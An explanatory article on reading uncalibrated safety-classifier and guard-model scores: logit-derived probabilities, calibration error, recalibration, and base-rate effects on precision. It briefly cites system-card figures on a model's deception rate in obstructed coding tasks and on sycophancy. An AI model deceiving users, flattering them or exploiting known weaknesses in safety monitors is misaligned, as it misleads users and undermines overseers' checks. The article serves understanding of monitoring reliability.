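# Communicating uncalibrated safety classifier scores to non-expert decision makers

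## What a safety classifier's number measures

A safety classifier, or detector, is a model that labels an item, such as a chat message, an image or an AI system's answer, as harmful or not harmful. AI companies run safety classifiers on the traffic of their products, where a detection may block a message or send it to a human reviewer, and on the outputs of new models before release. Most classifiers give each item a score, often between 0 and 1. Legislators, executives, judges and journalists read these scores, and percentages that companies compute from them, in system cards (the reports that AI companies publish with a new model), official reports and news stories.

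A score of 0.86 can safely be read as an 86 percent chance of harm only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, which means that they match observed frequencies. If they are, about 86 percent of the items that score 0.86 are harmful. Many scores are not calibrated, and many of the percentages in public documents are not scores for individual items.

### From item to flag

OpenAI's moderation service, which software developers can use for free to check text and images, is a typical safety classifier. For each item, it returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm, plus one overall flag. The worked example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, is a single frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The service flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence.

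A classifier flags an item when the item's score exceeds a threshold, which for this service can be below 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports an image that the service flagged for violence at 0.35. The war film scored 0.38 for graphic violence and was not flagged, so the two categories evidently have different thresholds. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a test suite for language models, had found the same pattern in an earlier version of the service. OpenAI does not return the thresholds with the scores, as another user in the thread complains.

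Setting a threshold means trading missed harmful content against harmless content wrongly flagged. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for prompts in Bangla, uses a refusal threshold of 0.43 in its research experiments and gives a lower one, 0.35, for deployments meant to catch more harmful prompts. A prompt that scores 0.40 would therefore be refused in deployment but not in the experiments. Developers who build on Google's Gemini models can choose their own setting, from "block few" to "block most", as described in Google's *Safety settings*. A flagged item also doesn't have to be blocked. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, describes systems that send only the items near the threshold to a human.

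The classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores a response as another model writes it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it gives a new probability that the response so far is unsafe, so a 500-token answer yields 500 numbers. A rule then has to combine these numbers into one verdict. A simple threshold would flag responses for isolated spikes, and a rule that required a long run of high values would miss a harmful two-word answer. The developers instead use a two-part rule, and once it flags a response, the response counts as unsafe whatever follows.

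### Where a guard model's "probability" comes from

Many classifiers for AI conversations are guard models, which are language models retrained to check what users write to another model and what that model answers. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at Meta. This guard model receives the conversation, a written policy that lists forbidden categories, and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its output. The score comes from the calculation the model makes before it writes that word, since the output itself contains no number.

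Before it produces a token, a language model computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more likely the token. To get a score, a developer takes the logits of just two tokens, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and rescales them so that the results sum to one. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the rule for any number of labels. For two it comes to:

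score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

The score depends only on the gap between u and s. Google's ShieldGemma is a guard model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text breaks a policy. The *ShieldGemma model card* includes code for this calculation and a sample result of 0.731, which is the score for a gap of exactly 1. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

Rescaling the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" to sum to 1 also hides how much probability the model gave to other words. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30, "safe" 0.10, and other words the remaining 0.60, the rescaled score is 0.75, even though the model was more likely to produce something other than a verdict.

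Some developers skip the rescaling. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card uses the probability of the first token as the probability of "unsafe". But a user's *Tutorial* on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, points out that Llama Guard 3's output starts with whitespace, so the verdict is not literally the first token. Another user, replying in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, ran a version of the model on two short exchanges. "Unsafe" got a probability of 0.9747 where an assistant told someone who felt low to go to a bar and get drunk, and "safe" got 0.9998 where the assistant explained how to stop a process on a Linux computer.

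A score of 0.9747 describes how often the model would produce a given label in repeated runs on the same text. The *Tutorial* gives the example of a 60 percent probability for "unsafe". If the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, about two runs in three will produce "unsafe" and the rest will produce "safe". This probability describes only one model's output on one text. Establishing how often texts of that kind turn out to be harmful requires a comparison with human judgments.

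"Unsafe" means that a text violates the policy given to the model. Under Inan and colleagues' policy, a response to a user who expresses an intention to self-harm is a violation if it doesn't include links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. A high score for a supportive reply without links would be correct under that policy, but it could mislead a judge who reads "unsafe" in its everyday sense.

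Other scores have different origins. In *FlexGuard* (2026), a model writes out a whole-number risk score by following a rubric, whose writers set a minimum of 21 points for any response with some relevance to a harm category. For *Trust The Typical* (2026), researchers needed continuous scores from guard models that give only verbal verdicts, so they assigned 0.9 to "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.05 to a named violation. A high number on that scale means safety, unlike on most others. *Interpretation modeling* (2023) explains the toxicity score of Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, as the share of people who would find a text toxic, so 0.81 means 81 percent.

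### What the published percentages are percentages of

The war film's 0.86 is a score for a single image. It is not a share of images or a measure of how much violence the image contains. When a service gives several category scores, users often reduce them to one by taking the largest, as Inan and colleagues did to compare moderation tools. The result is hard to read as a probability even when the category scores are good probabilities, because the chance that a text breaks at least one rule is usually greater than the largest single chance, and never smaller.

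A severity level rates how harmful content is, whereas a score expresses the classifier's confidence that the content is harmful. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* lists four grades for text and images: safe, low, medium and high. Its *Harm categories* explains that the level indicates how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, so "medium" is not a percentage. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for the probability and severity of harm. In the Gemini service, Google blocks content by probability alone, and warns developers that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severe.

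A classifier's confidence is a poor measure of severity. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk in text, tried to sort OpenAI's self-harm scores into four levels of increasing severity (indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt), using cutoffs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. Scores for neighboring levels overlapped, so no fixed cutoff separated them cleanly.

Software can blur the distinction between severity and probability before anyone sees the number. Mozilla.ai documents a library that lets developers swap one safety classifier for another, and every classifier in it reports a field named "score". The field holds severity rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for Microsoft's service (on the page *Azure Content Safety*), the highest category probability for OpenAI's (*OpenAI Moderation*), and the probability of the word "Yes" for Google's guard model (*ShieldGemma*). In a dashboard built on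 this library, a 0.5 could mean that content is halfway up a severity scale or that the probability of "Yes" is 50%.

A flagged share is the percentage of all items that a classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a "deception rate" of 0.17 for gpt-5-thinking on obstructed coding tasks, meaning that OpenAI's evaluation classified 17 percent of responses as deceptive. The card also reports that the prevalence of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell by 69 percent among free users compared with the older GPT-4o. This drop is relative to GPT-4o's rate, so it could describe a fall from 10 percent of responses to 3.1 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.031 percent.

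OpenAI's cards also give pass rates called "not_unsafe". An evaluator, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs, checks each response against OpenAI's policy, and the pass rate is the share of responses it does not grade as unsafe. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking scores 0.995 and GPT-4o scores 0.937 on prompts about non-violent crime that include a known jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. This means the evaluator graded 5 of every 1,000 gpt-5-thinking responses as unsafe, compared with 63 of every 1,000 GPT-4o responses. These rates don't describe ordinary use, and they can change a lot with the choice of prompts. On a set of conversations that OpenAI made difficult on purpose, the o4-mini model scored 0.724 for threatening hate speech.

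Accuracy figures measure the classifier or evaluator itself. To measure factual errors in GPT-5's claims, OpenAI used an evaluator with web access and had people check the same claims independently. The evaluator and the people agreed on 75 percent of the claims. This does not mean that 75 percent of the claims were true, or that the evaluator was wrong about the other 25 percent. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand, it found that the evaluator tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

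### What providers write about their scores

OpenAI has changed how it describes its moderation scores. An earlier version of its documentation, which a user quotes in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, called them raw scores that "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In September 2024 the company released a new model, and *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) described its scores as calibrated, so that they "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. Users could see the change. One replied to the forum version of the announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, with two sets of scores from the service, one with the new model and one with no model specified. Harassment went from 0.46 to 0.89, and graphic violence from 0.46 to 0.18.

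OpenAI's guide no longer contains the old warning. In late November 2026, it described each score as "the model's confidence" that the input contains content in the category, and advised developers to treat scores as signals rather than as automatic blocking decisions. That description does not use the word "probability", and OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, describes the scores only as "predicted by model". In the 2024 forum announcement, OpenAI told developers that their thresholds should work very similarly with future models, but the guide says that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as the model changes.

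Readers have little evidence with which to check the claim of calibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a single measure for each category, AUPRC, which summarises how well the scores rank violating texts above the rest across all possible thresholds. It is 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Scores can rank texts well even if they are all far too high, so these values don't show whether the scores are calibrated. The document gives no calibration measurements or thresholds. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their calibration tests because, they argued, the scores of such closed systems can't simply be read as probabilities.

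Google describes the score exactly in the ShieldGemma card, where it states that the models are meant to predict the probability that the next token is "Yes" or "No". It is less exact in the card for ShieldGemma 2, a later version for images, where it explains a higher "Yes" score as the model being confident. Meta calls its first-token value the "unsafe" class probability and leaves the developer to pick a threshold.

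### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Once a threshold turns scores into flags, every item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the detector flags it. For example, 100 of 10,000 conversations might be harmful, and a detector might flag 90 percent of the harmful ones and 2 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
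| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The standard measures are all fractions of this table, and they differ in what they divide by:

- Base rate, or prevalence, is the true share of harmful items in the data: 100 of 10,000.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags: 90 of 100.
- False positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 198 of 9,900.
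- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 90 of 288.

The flagged share is 288 of 10,000. The example is invented, but its rates are roughly realistic. For Llama Guard 3, Meta reports a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040 on its own test set of English responses. Measuring these rates requires a test set that people or other models have already labelled. A company that runs a detector on live traffic sees only the totals on the right, 288 flagged and 9,712 not flagged, until somebody reviews the conversations and sorts them into the two columns.

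## When a score of 0.9 means 90 percent

A classifier's scores are calibrated if, for every value s that a score can take,

P(harmful | score = s) = s

When a classifier's scores are calibrated, 90 percent of the items that score 0.9 are harmful. A single item can neither confirm nor refute this. A harmless item that scores 0.9 may be one of the ten in every hundred that calibrated scores allow for. Testing calibration requires many items that people have already labelled.

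Studies of guard models usually test a slightly different property, which Liu and colleagues write as P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p. Here ŷ is the label the model chooses, y is the correct label, and p̂ is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to ŷ. A guard model that scores a prompt at 0.1 for "unsafe" has chosen "safe" with a confidence of 0.9. If the model is calibrated in this sense, 90 percent of the labels it chooses with 90 percent confidence are correct, counting "safe" and "unsafe" labels together.

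Both definitions refer to a particular collection of items. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, stress that calibration is not built into a model, and that a model calibrated on one kind of data can lose its calibration on another.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst runs the classifier on labelled items and sorts its verdicts into bands by confidence. The analyst then plots a point for each band, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of verdicts that were right on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it.

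Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with each band weighted by the number of verdicts in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of verdicts and n_b is the number in band b. Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts in three bands:

| Confidence band | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
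|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.084 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.109, or 10.9 percent. All three points lie below the diagonal, so this model is overconfident. Its average confidence is 90 percent, but only 79 percent of its verdicts are right. The ECE alone would not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

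### Good ranking with bad calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a classifier ranks items. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If a classifier gives harmful items scores from 0.7 to 0.9 and harmless items scores from 0.1 to 0.3, its AUROC is 1, the best possible value. If a developer then divides every score by ten, the harmful items score between 0.07 and 0.09, which looks like a very low risk, but the AUROC is still 1. AUROC depends only on which of two items scores higher, so no strictly increasing change to the scores can affect it, as Afrin and Shihab prove.

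A classifier can also be calibrated but useless for telling harmful items from harmless ones. If 1 percent of items are harmful and the classifier gives every item a score of 0.01, the scores match the observed frequency exactly, but the AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### Measurements of guard models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine openly available guard models on twelve public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for users' prompts, at 14.4 percent, and MD-Judge had the lowest for models' responses, at 11.4 percent. According to the study, an ECE above 10 percent usually counts as poor. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4 percent on one set of prompts and 33.8 percent on another.

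The most common fault was overconfidence. On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100 percent confidence. Three of the nine models, MD-Judge and two versions of Nvidia's Aegis Guard, were not overconfident. The Llama Guard models erred mainly by missing harm. The first Llama Guard missed 61 percent of the harmful prompts in that set and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless ones, so its confident "safe" verdicts deserved particular caution.

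Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. On one set of them, the six guard models that can check prompts had ECEs between 34.9 and 69.3 percent. WildGuard had the lowest ECE and an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8 percent, which shows that a model can classify very well while its confidence is far off. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. This is because an F1 of 92.8 percent means at most 13.4 percent of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts.

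Newer guard models still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guard models on held-out benchmarks. The table shows six of them, with ranking quality measured by AUPRC, which OpenAI also publishes for its moderation service.

| Guard model | Average AUPRC (higher is better) | Average ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% |
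| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4% | 25.8% |

Qwen3Guard 8B ranked texts best of all thirteen models but came eighth in calibration. LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, was the best calibrated. It masks parts of the text and estimates how probable the missing words are, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. Its score comes from the difference between the two estimates, not from a verdict word.

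These ECEs are lower than those from 2024, but this is weak evidence of progress, because models tested in both studies also have lower ECEs in the newer one. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, WildGuard had an ECE of 33.8 percent in Liu and colleagues' tests and 20.6 percent in Lek and colleagues' tests. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had an ECE of 28.8 percent on that dataset when Lek and colleagues ran it in "strict" mode, and 4.5 percent in *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026). The F1 values also differ, at 66 and 79 percent, so the two teams were probably not testing the same verdicts. An ECE depends on the model's settings and the test data as well as the model, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

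When a guard model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning almost determines the verdict word, so that word's probability carries little information. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8 percent of one such model's scores were at zero or one. The study's own guard model, which gives its verdict without any reasoning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3 percent.

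### Evaluators' stated confidence

Many evaluators are commercial models whose providers don't release token probabilities, so Pham and colleagues could not calculate an expected calibration error (ECE) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2. The usual substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right.

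Afrin and Shihab asked evaluator models for the probability, from 0 to 1, that another model's answer was correct. The tasks included mathematics, programming and summarization, but not safety. Eight small open models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 39 percent. The study also reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and an evaluator that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The eight small models averaged 0.414, which is worse than that baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232, only slightly better than that baseline.

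In other tests, models rate their confidence in their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been at a particular place and time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, did worst, at 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so these differences partly reflect how many questions each model got right.

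A model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose models whether to flag texts from seven safety benchmarks, and recorded both the token probability of each decision and the confidence the model stated on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated confidence was better calibrated for every model, although it can take only ten values.

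### Repairing the scores

Recalibration methods adjust the scores of an existing model without retraining it. A guard model's score can be written as 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". Three of the four methods below amount to changing g.

Temperature scaling divides the gap by a number T, the temperature:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores toward 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. With T = 2, a gap of 5 gives 0.92 instead of 0.993, and a gap of 2 gives 0.73 instead of 0.88. To choose T, a developer tries different values on labelled items and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss. An item's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A wrong verdict has a log loss of 4.6 if the confidence was 99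 percent, but only 0.9 if it was 60 percent.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it can work with few labels. It preserves the order of the items and every verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but verdicts at other thresholds can change. For example, a temperature of 2 lowers a score of 0.92 to 0.78, so a developer who flags items above 0.9 has to choose a new threshold after recalibrating.

Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on a single dataset of 450 prompts and applied it to all the other datasets. The average ECE for responses fell by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine models, but rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent for MD-Judge. Labels from the same source as the test data helped more. On one set of prompts, the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 28.6 percent, which fell to 26.0 percent with the temperature from the 450-prompt dataset and to 19.9 percent with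 a temperature chosen on 100 labelled items from the same collection as the test prompts.

Other studies report much larger gains where the labels and the test items come from the same source. Hu chose temperatures on half of the benchmark items and tested them on the other half. The ECE of six general-purpose models fell to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature reduced the guard model's ECE from 4.3 to 1.5 percent.

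Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × g + b)))

The number a has the same effect as 1/T, and b moves all the scores up or down. Adjusting b helps with a classifier that flags too readily, which temperature scaling can't correct. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a gap of g = 1 gives a score of 0.38 instead of 0.73, so the verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe". Stated confidence has no logits, so ln(s / (1 − s)) replaces g, where s is the stated probability.

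Platt scaling needs labelled examples of both harmful and harmless items, and its second fitted number makes it more likely to fit the quirks of a small sample. Liu and colleagues did not test it. Afrin and Shihab fitted it to 24 labelled answers from one task and applied it to another, which made the evaluator's Brier score worse in 34 percent of cases. Temperature scaling worsened the score in 13 percent of cases, and in 9 percent when they fitted it to 16 labelled answers from the new task. Even then, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 25 percent.

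Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts labelled items by score and finds where the share of harmful items falls as the score rises. Suppose that 30 percent of items scoring 0.6 are harmful, 50 percent of those scoring 0.7, and 40 percent of those scoring 0.8. The last two groups are out of order, so the method merges them and, if they are equally large, gives both a new score of 0.45. The new scores form a staircase that can follow any rising curve. The method needs considerably more labels than the others because each step's score is calculated only from the items in that step. Merging also creates ties, which can change the ranking measure. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with 24 labels, average AUROC fell from 0.611 to 0.589. Liu and colleagues did not test isotonic regression either.

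Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The developer gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. The method divides each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the empty input, and the developer must then rescale the two results to sum to one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one version of Aegis Guard gave an empty prompt a 70.6 percent probability of being unsafe. For that model, the correction turns a score of 0.80 into 0.62 and 0.60 into 0.38.

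Contextual calibration can change a score greatly when a model strongly prefers one label. WildGuard gave the empty prompt a 99.5 percent probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, and a prompt that scored 0.01 ends up at 0.67. WildGuard's average ECE for prompts rose from 14.4 to 24.1 percent. The other five models' ECE for prompts fell, but by only 0.2 to 2.9 points, and for responses the method made most models' calibration worse. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call contextual calibration impressively effective for prompts, though they conclude that no single method fully solves the problem.

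Calibrating a model during training can work better than correcting its scores afterward. Pham and colleagues trained a small guard model on the same cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. During training, they penalized the model when its confidence differed from its reliability across formats, and penalized overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 30 percent without this penalty. Corrections applied after training reduced it to 18 percent with temperature scaling and 15 percent with contextual calibration, while training with the penalty reduced it to 8 percent.

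### What a low average can hide

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the analyst divides confidence scores into bands. For example, a classifier might give 500 verdicts with a confidence of 0.7 and 500 with a confidence of 0.9, and be right on 80 percent of each group. With a separate band for each group, the ECE is 10 percent. With one band covering both, average confidence and accuracy are both 80 percent, so the ECE is zero. Liu and colleagues used fifteen bands, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten.

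Narrow bands cause the opposite problem in small samples. If a band contains two verdicts with a confidence of 0.9, the share that is right can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. This affects one of Liu and colleagues' findings, that a guard model's calibration depends on which AI system wrote the responses. One guard model had an ECE of 3.0 percent on 62 responses from a model called Qwen and 30.1 percent on 45 responses from one called Solar. Each set was spread over fifteen bands, so chance could account for some of the difference. The Brier score doesn't use bands, but it mixes calibration with accuracy.

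An average over everyone can also hide errors for particular groups. Suppose that among messages scoring 0.8, 90 percent of the English ones and 70 percent of the Bangla ones are harmful. If there are equally many of each, 80 percent of all messages with that score are harmful, so the classifier looks calibrated even though the score is too low for English and too high for Bangla. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports that errors cancel out in this way in small classifiers that predict whether a language model will succeed at a task. Classifiers trained on English still ranked items usefully in other languages, but their calibration was worse, and the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages.

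Calibration can also vary by kind of text. In Lek and colleagues' tests, WildGuard's expected calibration error averaged 10.9 percent, but it was 3 percent on one set of prompts and 24 percent on a set of harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

Calibration can differ just as much between harmful and harmless items. Hu found that one general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an ECE of 3 percent on harmful items and 73 percent on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged 85 percent of the harmless items. Such figures need careful interpretation because even a calibrated model would show some difference. If a model gives 100 items a score of 0.8 and 80 of them are harmful, it is calibrated. But if it flags all 100, it is right about every harmful item and wrong about every harmless one, so the gap between score and accuracy is 0.2 for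 the harmful items and 0.8 for the harmless ones. A separate ECE for each class therefore reflects which way a model errs as well as how well it is calibrated.

An average that pools "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts can mislead someone reading a flagged item's score. Suppose a guard model gives 1,000 verdicts with 90 percent confidence, of which 900 are "safe" and 100 are "unsafe". If 864 of the "safe" verdicts and 36 of the "unsafe" ones are right, then 90 percent of all the verdicts are right and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But only 36 percent of the items that scored 0.9 for harm are harmful. A reliability diagram that plots the harm score against the share of harmful items would show the error, because the point for 0.9 would sit at 0.36.

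## How likely it is that a flag is right

Someone told that a detector flagged a conversation usually wants to know how likely the conversation is to be harmful. This probability is the detector's precision, which depends on its recall, its false positive rate and the base rate of harmful conversations. When harm is rare, the base rate has the largest effect, and people tend to overlook it.

### Counting right and wrong flags

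The detector in the earlier example flags 90 percent of harmful conversations and 2 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, it produces 90 right flags and 198 wrong ones, a precision of 31 percent. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 99 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so flagging even 2 percent of them produces more wrong flags than right ones.

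If only 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a much smaller share of the same detector's flags are right, about 4 percent. Among 100,000 conversations, it again correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones, but it also wrongly flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The table shows the same detector at five base rates.

| Base rate | Right flags per 100,000 conversations | Wrong flags per 100,000 conversations | Precision |
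|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

A developer who tests this detector on a set in which half the conversations are harmful will measure a precision of 98 percent. That figure is correct for the test set but far too high for a service where 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful. A precision figure is therefore hard to use without the base rate of the test data.

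Accuracy, the share of items that a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1 percent, this detector is 97.9 percent accurate, although most of its flags are wrong. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The counting above follows a formula:

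precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of harmful items with the number of harmless ones. A base rate of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. The number of right flags is the number of harmful items times recall, and the number of wrong flags is the number of harmless items times the false positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives:

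odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall / false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more probable a flag is for a harmful item than for a harmless one. For the detector in the example, it is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. A flag therefore turns odds of 1 to 99 into 45 to 99, which is a probability of 45 out of 144, or 31 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag turns odds of 1 to 999 into 45 to 999, which is a probability of 45 out of 1,044, or about 4 percent.

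The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is, regardless of how common harm is, which is why forensic experts use it in court. Meta reports a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040 for Llama Guard 3, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 23. If those rates held on a service where 1 percent of responses were harmful, about 19 percent of the flags would be right.

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) exceeds the odds against harm, which are 99 at a base rate of 1 percent and 999 at a base rate of 0.1 percent. For rare harms, if the false positive rate is clearly higher than the base rate, most flags are wrong even if recall is 100 percent.

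The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the share of harmful items that the detector misses divided by the share of harmless items that it does not flag, here 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.1. In the first example, the chance that a conversation is harmful falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 970 if it is not flagged.

A second detector can strengthen the evidence. Suppose it has the same recall and false positive rate as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. If both flag a conversation, the odds of harm rise from 1:99 to 2,025:99 (45 × 45 = 2,025), which is a 95 percent chance. But if both detectors flag exactly the same conversations, the chance stays at 31 percent after the second flag. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two similar detectors can therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

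### What moving the threshold does

Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so recall and the false positive rate either fall or stay the same. The next table shows invented results for four thresholds on the same 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful. The 0.5 row shows the detector used so far.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
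|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% | 45 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% | 297 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 70 | 1 | 97% | 2,970 |

Suppose human reviewers read every flagged conversation. If the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, they read 800 fewer conversations and miss 8 more harmful ones, which saves 100 readings per additional miss. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 saves only about 7 readings per additional miss, and going from 0.8 to 0.95 saves fewer than 2. Whether raising the threshold is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. A company might accept many wrong flags if each takes a reviewer a minute, but very few if each closes an account or alerts the police.

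Precision usually rises with the threshold, but not always. If a detector gives its highest scores to harmless crime fiction, for example, a very high threshold could discard the correct flags and keep the false ones.

The table also shows why precision should be reported with recall. A vendor could truthfully advertise the last row as "97 percent precision" even though the detector misses 70 of 100 harmful conversations.

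### Two different rates in an EU report

In 2021 the European Union adopted a temporary law that let messaging and email providers scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Scanning was voluntary, and the law exempted it from EU rules on the confidentiality of communications. The law also required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to report on how the scanning worked, including its errors. The Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), COM(2025) 740, covers 2023 and 2024.

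Providers find known material by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of images that people have already identified as illegal. New material has no stored fingerprint, so providers need a classifier to find it. The Commission's example is a classifier from Thorn, which develops tools against child sexual abuse. Thorn says the classifier can run at 99 percent precision, and the Commission adds, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate".

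A precision of 99 percent means that 1 in 100 flagged images is legal, while a false positive rate of 0.1 percent means that the classifier flags 1 in 1,000 of the legal images it checks. Calculating one from the other requires the recall and the base rate.

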